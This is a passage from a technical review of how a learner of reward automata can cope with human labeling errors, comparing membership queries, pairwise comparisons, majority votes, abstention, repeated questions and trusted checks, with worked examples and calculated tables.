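The learner can ask the same labeler a different kind of question. Shah and colleagues built a learner that chooses between membership queries and comparisons based on how much effort each takes. It doesn't require the labeler to make different errors on the two kinds of question, but their framework shows when answers to one kind could correct answers to the other.

Their comparisons mean something different from REMAP's. A labeler may rank one failure above another, or one success above another, as long as no failure ranks above a success. For example, they may rank a robot holding coffee (*c*) above one that has hit a chair (*x*), even though both have output 0. They may also call two sequences incomparable.

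In each round, a constraint solver finds up to two candidate automata that fit all the answers so far. The learner collects up to four sequences on which the candidates disagree. From these it picks one membership query and one comparison, each chosen so that even the least helpful answer leaves as few candidates as possible. To decide between the two questions, it gives each a loss,

loss = (price of the question / price of the dearer kind) · (share of candidates that remain).

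The learner uses two strategies to make the choice. One assumes the worst answer other than "incomparable", which is excluded because it never rules anything out. The other uses the average of past losses, so it favors comparisons less if the labeler keeps calling sequences incomparable. The learner gradually gives more weight to whichever strategy has done better.

Shah and colleagues tested this on a robot that must dry off after touching water before it recharges. A program gave the answers, with about a tenth of pairs incomparable. Each time the price of a membership query doubled, the learner used an average of 2.03 more comparisons for every membership query it saved. In a second test, on preferences such as how long a passenger will wait and how close the car may come to others, the figure was 2.4. (The paper says the additional questions there were membership queries, presumably by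 mistake.)

The results behind these averages vary widely between tasks. The next table uses the paper's results for the Tomita languages, a standard benchmark of seven small automata, with one membership query counted as eight comparisons. The last three columns are calculated from those results and leave out equivalence queries, whose number was the same for both methods.

| Language | Membership queries, alone | Membership queries, mixed | Comparisons, mixed | Comparisons per membership query saved | Cost, alone | Cost, mixed |
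|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 28.8 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 2.3 | 56.0 | 36.1 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 3.5 | 58.4 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 8.6 | 132.8 | 138.7 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 1.3 | 91.2 | 42.7 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 53.6 | 47.3 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 12.1 | 149.6 | 176.3 |

For languages 4 and 7, which need the most questions, the mixed method costs more than membership queries alone, measured by the query costs it was given. The loss it uses to choose queries may explain this. Suppose a membership query would leave half the candidates, a comparison would leave 95% of them, and the membership query costs eight times as much. The loss is then 0.5 for the membership query and about 0.12 for the comparison, so the learner favors the comparison. But halving the candidates would take 14 such comparisons, at a total cost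 of 14 instead of 8.

Collecting both comparisons and single-item labels could be worthwhile if each helped reveal mistakes in the other. Even if people mislabel comparisons less often than single items, comparisons can correct a persistent error only if the labeler gets them right for the same sequences they misjudge alone. This depends on the cause of the error. A labeler who misses an early collision through inattention may notice it when two recordings run side by side. If the camera never shows the collision, or if the labeler believes that early bumps don't matter, they will make the same mistake in both kinds of label.

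Even when the comparison is right, the learner must choose a pair that can reveal the conflict. Suppose the labeler has called both *cd* and *xcd* successes, then notices the collision and says that *cd* is better. This contradicts the two earlier answers in REMAP, but not in Shah and colleagues' framework, where one success may rank above another. The learner should instead compare *xcd* with ε, which the labeler has called a failure. If the labeler says that ε is better or equally good, no automaton fits both the comparison and the labels for *xcd* and ε.

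When answers contradict each other, their learner drops the whole set, which here includes the correct comparison as well as the false yes. Shah and colleagues tested the method on one Tomita language and found that the learner needed more questions as the proportion of wrong answers grew. A program gave those answers too, so there is still no evidence on whether people's errors in the two forms coincide.

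### Asking other people

Three labelers might each overlook obstacles in a different part of the trip. The first misses them before the coffee, the second between the coffee and the desk, and the third after the delivery. At most one of them mislabels any given sequence, so a majority vote on membership queries is always right.

A vote on comparisons can still fail, because a comparison can include two sequences that fool different people.

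| Comparison | First labeler | Second labeler | Third labeler | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *xcd* with *cxd* | *xcd* better | *cxd* better | equally good | none |
| *xcd* with ε | *xcd* better | equally good | equally good | equally good |
| *cxd* with ε | equally good | *cxd* better | equally good | equally good |

The right answer is "equally good" in all three rows. The learner therefore does better comparing each doubtful sequence with one that all the labelers judge correctly, such as ε, than with another doubtful sequence.

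When two labelers disagree, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. A third opinion is needed only for these disagreements, so it can come from someone with little time for labeling, such as the designer. If both labelers make the same mistake, they don't disagree, so the designer doesn't review it.

Shared mistakes also limit how much a larger panel helps. Suppose each of three labelers misjudges 10% of sequences. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8%. If half of each person's errors come from a habit all three share, the majority is wrong on about 5.8%. Adding more people with the same habit brings this down toward 5% but never below it. Labelers who learn the task from the same instructions or watch recordings from the same camera will share many of their errors, so adding a camera angle may help more than adding ten labelers.

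Language models can check each other's work in a similar way. In one of CAPAL's prompting methods, Chen and colleagues had a second "teacher" model check whether the first model's reasoning matched the question and the task description. If the reasoning matched but the answer was wrong, the procedure reversed the answer. If the reasoning did not match, the first model tried again with a revised prompt. By the error rates given earlier, roughly two thirds of the errors remained after this review.

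Other research on learning from several imperfect sources of preferences includes regret bounds (limits on the reward lost while learning) by Shi and colleagues and the TriTrust-PBRL method, both from 2026, but neither addresses learning automata. A learner for reward automata would also have to consider that people may disagree because they want different things. If two of three labelers think a bump after the delivery shouldn't cancel the reward, a majority vote will produce an automaton that keeps the reward. Calling that a correction assumes that the designer holds the minority view by mistake.

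### Letting the labeler abstain

A labeler who notices early bumps but isn't sure whether the designer minds them can say that they aren't sure. In what Angluin and colleagues call a limited membership query, an answer may be missing but is never wrong. They give two versions of the goal. In the strict version, the final automaton must be right about every sequence. In the other, it may do anything on the sequences the labeler declined to judge, on the view that if a person can't classify a borderline case, its classification doesn't matter. A reward designer would usually want the strict version, because an agent may well end up in a borderline case.

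In the strict version, missing answers are never harder for the learner to handle than wrong ones, and can be much easier, since the learner could replace each "I don't know" with a guess and treat it as a possible error. For formulas with n variables and no negations, Angluin and colleagues prove bounds that grow by at most one equivalence query and n membership queries for each missing answer. Each wrong answer adds on the order of n equivalence queries and n³ membership queries. With 20 variables, that is at most 20 membership queries per missing answer and some multiple of 8,000 per wrong answer. These are upper limits for formulas, and the paper gives no such detailed comparison for automata.

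The coffee task shows why missing answers are easier to correct than wrong ones. The unsure labeler says "I don't know" only when the answer depends on the early bump. They can answer no for *x*, which includes no delivery, but can't judge *xcd*. In the coffee table, they leave 11 sequences unanswered, the same 11 that the overconfident labeler gets wrong. Exactly two four-state automata fit the remaining answers: the designer's and the one that ignores early obstacles. A single trusted output for *xcd* is enough to choose between them. With the overconfident labeler, the same output would contradict one answer and leave ten wrong ones in place.

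The gaps in this example follow a rule. Angluin and colleagues describe a model of that case by Frazier and others, called the consistently ignorant teacher. The teacher may not answer "I don't know" if the answer follows from what they have already said. The learner has to reproduce the teacher's yes, no and "I don't know" exactly, and it can do this efficiently when the gaps are the cases on which a fixed number of automata disagree. The unsure labeler's gaps are the cases on which the two four-state automata disagree, and the machine that reproduces all three answers has seven states. Only one state outputs "I don't know", and the robot reaches it by hitting something early and then delivering the coffee. If the designer sets that output to 0, the machine reduces to the designer's automaton, and if they set it to 1, it reduces to the biased one.

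Comparisons can carry the same information. The unsure labeler can't say whether *xcd* is as good as *cd* or as bad as ε, but they can say that *xcd* and *xxcd* are equally good, because bumps count either in both sequences or in neither. REMAP could assign all the doubtful deliveries the same unknown value, which one trusted output would determine. This would require a fourth permitted answer and a way to sort sequences that REMAP can't fully rank, and the published algorithm has neither.

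All of this depends on labelers recognizing when they don't know the answer. Angluin and Slonim didn't need this condition because they assumed that a coin flip decided which answers were missing. The labeler who never notices the obstacle has no reason to abstain and will answer *xcd* with full confidence.

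## How can a learner tell which errors it faces and divide its questions?

People who compare recordings of robots can't easily tell how reliable their own answers are. Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, asked 42 people to compare 105 pairs of recordings in which a robot arm picks up a can and drops it into a bin. Ten pairs came up a second time without warning. Half of the participants saw two videos side by side, and they gave the same answer to a repeated pair 79% of the time. The other half used an interface that also marked key moments and unusual features, and they gave the same answer 89% of the time. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in how confident they felt, and both gave neutral answers when asked whether they might be overlooking important details.

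The learner therefore has to work out the kind of error from the answers, and every question it asks to do this adds to the labeler's work. A comparison took about 12 seconds with the ordinary interface. At that speed, the 34,821 answers in the earlier majority-vote example would take about 114 hours instead of 48.

### How often people reverse themselves

Suppose each comparison has two possible answers and every answer is right with the same probability p. Two answers to the same question then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 79% corresponds to p = 0.88 or p = 0.12, because swapping p and 1 − p leaves the formula unchanged. Agreement would also be 79% if people always gave the same answer on 58% of the pairs and flipped a coin on the other 42%.

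The improvement to 89% is also hard to interpret. The aided interface monitored consistency, suggested a break to labelers who contradicted themselves and encouraged those who didn't. Some labelers may have tried harder to remember their earlier answers, which would raise agreement without making any answer more accurate.

Memory matters less if the repeats come days later. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, or 74% when their first preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight. Every original choice favored one of the two answers, so a switch to "about the same" counted as disagreement. With so few pairs, the overall figure is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way. People may also be more or less consistent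 about robots than about chatbots.

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, had 50 people judge each pair of recordings of a simulated two-legged walker learning to stand, walk or run. They compared the majority's choices with those of a program that chose whichever recording earned more reward under a handwritten formula. In the first round, the majority matched the program on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running.

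The mismatches don't show that the crowd had persistent errors. Agreement among people in that round was barely better than chance, and if each person is right 55% of the time, a majority vote of 50 people is right only about three times in four. The crowd also sometimes called a pair equal, which the program never did, and each of those ties counted as a mismatch. It also isn't clear that the crowd was wrong. After the first round, walkers trained on the crowd's labels did better on all three tasks than those trained on the program's, although the order reversed by the end of training.

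The labels people agreed on most weren't the most useful either. When Metcalf and colleagues trained a walker to walk using the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, it earned 56% of the reward of a walker trained directly on the formula. With 100 randomly chosen pairs, it earned 87%.

### Errors with a rule behind them

Some human errors probably come from how people watch and remember a recording. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) discusses limited memory, anchoring on a first impression, and the peak-end rule, by which people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. A labeler who follows the peak-end rule might prefer *cdx* to *x* because the robot delivered coffee at one point, even though both sequences have output 0. A finite-state machine can also implement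 this rule, since it only has to store the best moment so far and the latest event.

Early and colleagues represent such effects as a hidden state that accumulates while the person watches. They point out that this state may describe the task (whether the robot has picked up a key) or the person (what mood earlier events have left them in). A learner that fits both kinds of state in the same way can't distinguish between them. Their experiments used labels generated by a program, with some swapped at random, so they don't measure how often people make these errors.

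A labeler may also be answering a different question from the one the learner meant to ask. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes labelers who add up the reward collected in a recording from those who judge how good the decisions were or what outcome they lead to. A labeler who prefers *c* to the empty sequence because the robot has made progress is in the second group. In the paper's experiments, people's answers moved close to a chosen rule when they saw the relevant numbers or were trained in the rule, though training did not always carry over to a new task, possibly because it tired people out. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some settings. A learner can therefore test for such a bias by rewording its question. If the answers shift systematically, at least one of the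 two wordings is producing errors.

### Which studies can separate the two kinds?

A study can separate random from persistent errors if the same person judges the same comparison more than once and the right answer is known. Lyu and colleagues repeated their pairs, as did *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, but both asked for participants' own preferences, so there was no right answer to check the responses against. Metcalf and colleagues had a reference answer, but nobody judged the same pair twice. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes inconsistency within one person from disagreement between people, but does not measure that inconsistency.

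*Human Feedback Guided Reinforcement Learning for Unknown Temporal Tasks* (Smith and Wang, 2025) comes closest to the setting of reward automata. Smith and Wang build a weighted finite automaton from people's comparisons and use it to track progress through a task. The automaton's transitions carry numbers that combine into a score. In a small grid world, their agents learned tasks that they would otherwise have failed to learn. The comparisons were evidently good enough for this, but we can't tell from the agents' success how many answers were wrong or whether the same errors would recur.

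Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer each divisibility question 30 times. Their test meets both conditions, but it involved a language model answering yes/no questions. No study of people comparing robot recordings appears to meet both.

Asking about each pair twice would already be informative if the right answers were known. Suppose that 90% of comparisons have p = 0.8 and the other 10% have p = 0.2. Of the comparisons answered wrongly the first time, 38% would be wrong again, but of those answered correctly, only 22% would be wrong the second time. These two figures would be equal if every comparison had the same error rate, so a gap shows that errors cluster on particular comparisons. Showing that the labeler answers some of these wrongly more often than correctly requires asking more than twice.

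### What repetition misses

In this example, a learner without the right answers can't detect the wrong majorities. Two answers to the same comparison agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, whether p = 0.8 or p = 0.2. If the learner keeps asking, the answers to every comparison settle at a split of about 80 to 20, whether the majority is right or wrong.

*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) nevertheless uses only repeats to weight its participants' votes. It repeats 20 of its 1,800 scenarios about how a robot should act and gives more weight to participants who answer consistently. This is reasonable for collecting personal preferences, which is its purpose. But it could mislead a learner trying to recover a designer's specification, because a labeler who overlooks every obstacle would get the full weight of 1, while a careful labeler with p = 0.9 would get 0.82.

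*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to consistency checks on people who rate AI answers. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass such a check, even if the researchers meant something else.

They also found that, in a set of harm ratings on a 100-point scale, the less consistent half of annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average, and that removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Part of this may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Either way, a learner that selects labelers for consistency may also favor labelers with a particular opinion.

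Repeating a question reveals more if an irrelevant detail, such as the order of the options, changes between repeats. In *Robots in the City* (2026), two language models chose between two images of a street, each with a delivery robot, a humanoid robot or no robot. They repeated their choice 81% and 82% of the time when the images kept their positions, but only 74% and 75% when the images swapped sides. On the hardest pair, one model's agreement fell from 65% to 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance, so most of its apparent consistency on that pair came from the positions of the images. A learner should therefore swap the two sequences in half of its repeats, which requires no extra questions.

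### What contradictions among three sequences reveal

REMAP compares so few pairs that it rarely checks three sequences against each other in all three ways. A learner can do this deliberately. Take *c*, *d* and *x*, which all have output 0. If the labeler says that *c* is better than *d* but that both are as good as *x*, no ranking fits the three answers. With two permitted outputs and "equally good" as a third answer, any single error among three comparisons leads to a contradiction of this kind. At a pair-level error rate of 10%, 27% of such triples would contain an error, and about 95% of those would show a contradiction. (This assumes that false answers split evenly between "better" and "worse".)

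The test is much weaker if the labeler must always choose a winner and the three sequences have different outputs. In that case, only about a third of the triples with an error produce a cycle, and the rest look like an ordinary ranking in the wrong order.

Random errors also cause contradictions, so the learner has to repeat all three questions several times. If the majority answers are consistent, the original mistake was probably random. If they still contradict each other, at least one comparison has a persistent error, but the learner can't tell which one from the contradiction alone.

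A labeler who has misjudged *c* itself will say that *c* is better than both *d* and *x*, and that *d* and *x* are equal. These answers are consistent, and closing more triples around *c* will only add more consistent answers. A patterned bias that amounts to a ranking passes the test for the same reason. The labeler who calls two outcomes equal whenever they differ by 0.15 or less fails the test, but that labeler's contradictions occur only between outcomes of nearly equal value.

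### What a growing automaton reveals

Scattered sequence-level errors leave triples consistent but tend to make the automaton grow, as they did in the experiments with noisy versions of L*. A learner that keeps adding states as answers arrive may be fitting such errors. But the task may instead be large, or the labeler may be keeping a count that no finite automaton can track, like the labeler who weighs desk visits against collisions.

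Questions about new sequences can help distinguish these cases. If the added states reflect the task, or a rule the labeler follows, the larger automaton will predict the labeler's answers better than the smaller one. States that only fit scattered errors won't improve these predictions, because the errors on new sequences fall elsewhere.

A patterned bias also passes this test. Suppose the labeler overlooks obstacles that come before the coffee and misjudges a random 10% of sequences. On fresh sequences from REMAP's sampler, the biased automaton would disagree with the labeler 10% of the time, and the designer's automaton would disagree 13.2% of the time. A learner that chooses the automaton with the better predictions will therefore choose the biased one. The learner can't detect the bias from the automaton's size either, because both automata have four states.

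Some filters for neural reward models use a related signal, dropping labels to which the model assigns very low probability. Yuan and colleagues tested one on crowdsourced comparisons of simulated robots. Each additional 10% of labels they flipped at random lowered the average score by about 2.5 points for the filtered model and about 6.8 for an unfiltered transformer. The filter helped little when the labels came from more people with different criteria. On manipulation tasks, where the researchers describe the labels as mostly consistent, a simple reward model had an average success rate of 62.5% with the filter and 62.7% without it.

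### A test with trusted answers

Only an outside check can expose errors that are both stable and consistent with each other. The learner can make this check more informative by repeating each question first. For example, it could ask 40 comparisons nine times each, take the majority answer to each, and compare these answers with the right ones from a trusted source.

If every comparison has p = 0.8, the majority of nine answers is wrong 2% of the time, and the learner will find three or more mistakes among the 40 comparisons in about 4% of such tests. If 10% of the comparisons have p = 0.2 instead, it will find three or more in about 86% of tests. The test takes 360 ordinary answers and 40 trusted ones. If the learner asked about each comparison once, the expected error rates would be 20% and 26%, which are too close to tell apart reliably with 40 checks.

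A learner can also use the vote split to choose which answers to check. After each comparison has been asked three times, 2–1 votes are wrong 26% of the time in the mixed case, and 3–0 votes 11%. Checking the 2–1 votes corrects more mistakes, but about 70% of these are random errors that further repeats would have removed. Among wrong 3–0 votes, 88% come from the comparisons with p = 0.2. To find out whether persistent errors exist, a learner should therefore check the 3–0 votes first.

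### Dividing a fixed number of answers

Suppose the learner needs 500 verdicts and can collect 4,500 answers, or nine per verdict. A verdict might be on whether a sequence has output 1, or on which of two states a beginning leads to. As before, 90% of the initial comparisons have p = 0.8 and 10% have p = 0.2. Repeating the question reduces the error as follows.

| Askings per comparison | Wrong verdicts | What one trusted answer is worth, in further repeats |
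|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0% | 7 |
| 3 | 18.3% | 10 |
| 5 | 14.6% | 15 |
| 7 | 12.7% | 23 |
| 9 | 11.6% | 36 |

However many times the learner repeats its questions, the error never falls below 10%. The last column compares the effect of one more answer of each kind. After the learner has asked about each comparison nine times, a trusted answer to a randomly chosen comparison removes 0.116 wrong verdicts on average, while one more ordinary answer removes about 0.003. So if the designer's time costs 20 times as much as the labeler's, the learner should stop repeating questions after asking each about seven times and use the rest of its budget for trusted answers.

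The learner can also base a verdict on nine answers by using nine reference sequences, nine endings or nine labelers, with one answer from each. If the persistent errors are independent across whatever the learner varies, each answer is wrong with probability 0.26, and the majority of nine is wrong 5.7% of the time. If they aren't, the learner gains nothing over repeating the question.

| Source of the persistent errors | Nine repeats | Nine references | Nine endings | Nine labelers |
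|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pair | 11.6% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| The sequence | 11.6% | 11.6% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| A rule that one labeler follows | 11.6% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 5.7% |
| A rule that all labelers share | 11.6% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 11.6% |

Over 500 verdicts, an 11.6% error rate means about 58 mistakes, and a 5.7% rate means about 29. These figures are calculated from the assumed probabilities, not measured. Each column also depends on conditions the learner may not be able to meet.

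References are useful if the learner knows their outputs. If the learner has the wrong output for 10% of them, the error after nine answers rises from 5.7% to 10.9%, which removes nearly all their advantage over repeats. A learner with only a few trusted references can use them for the verdicts that matter most, such as those that separate two states in a single column.

To use new endings, the learner needs two candidate states and several endings that separate them. To decide whether a beginning leads to "failed" or "no coffee", it can add *cd*, *ccd*, *dcd* and so on, and compare each result with a known delivery. Longer recordings may also be harder to judge. If they raise the error rate of a single answer from 26% to about 31%, nine endings are no longer better than nine repeats.

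Adding new labelers is worthwhile if they make mistakes on different questions. If half of each person's persistent errors come from a habit that all nine share, the error after nine answers is 8.3% instead of 5.7%. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) estimates each labeler's reliability instead of counting all votes equally. Agents trained this way did better in most cases than agents trained on majority votes, especially when labelers' error rates varied widely. But without right answers, such a method has to infer reliability from how the labelers agree with each other, so if most of them share a habit that causes errors, it will rate them as reliable.

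Repeats are the best option if the errors are random. They remove these errors as quickly as the alternatives do, need no references or additional people, and may take less time because the labeler has already seen the recordings. They are also the only one of the four options that works when the learner needs this labeler's judgment of one particular pair.

When a shared rule causes the errors, the learner has to get trusted answers, and one of them can lead to far more corrections than the single corrected verdict per answer counted in the earlier table. If the rule affects 10% of verdicts, 29 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, and the first one found can lead to the others. Suppose the trusted source labels *cd* a success and *xcd* a failure, while the labelers call both successes. The two sequences differ only in the early obstacle, so the learner can next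 ask the trusted source about other sequences with an early obstacle.

The learner can use the results of the test with 40 trusted answers to decide how to spend the rest of the budget. In the mixed case, it will find four or five wrong majorities on average. For each, it can try nine references, then nine endings if the verdict is still wrong, then nine other labelers if that also fails. This takes at most 135 further answers for five comparisons, and the learner can then use the first change that usually corrects the verdict for the remaining questions. With the 360 answers for the test, the total is at most 11% of the budget. So few cases give only a rough indication, so the learner should keep checking a few unanimous votes.

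If nobody can supply trusted answers, the safest questions to ask a single labeler are ones with new endings. Under the table's assumptions, new endings are never worse than repeats or references.
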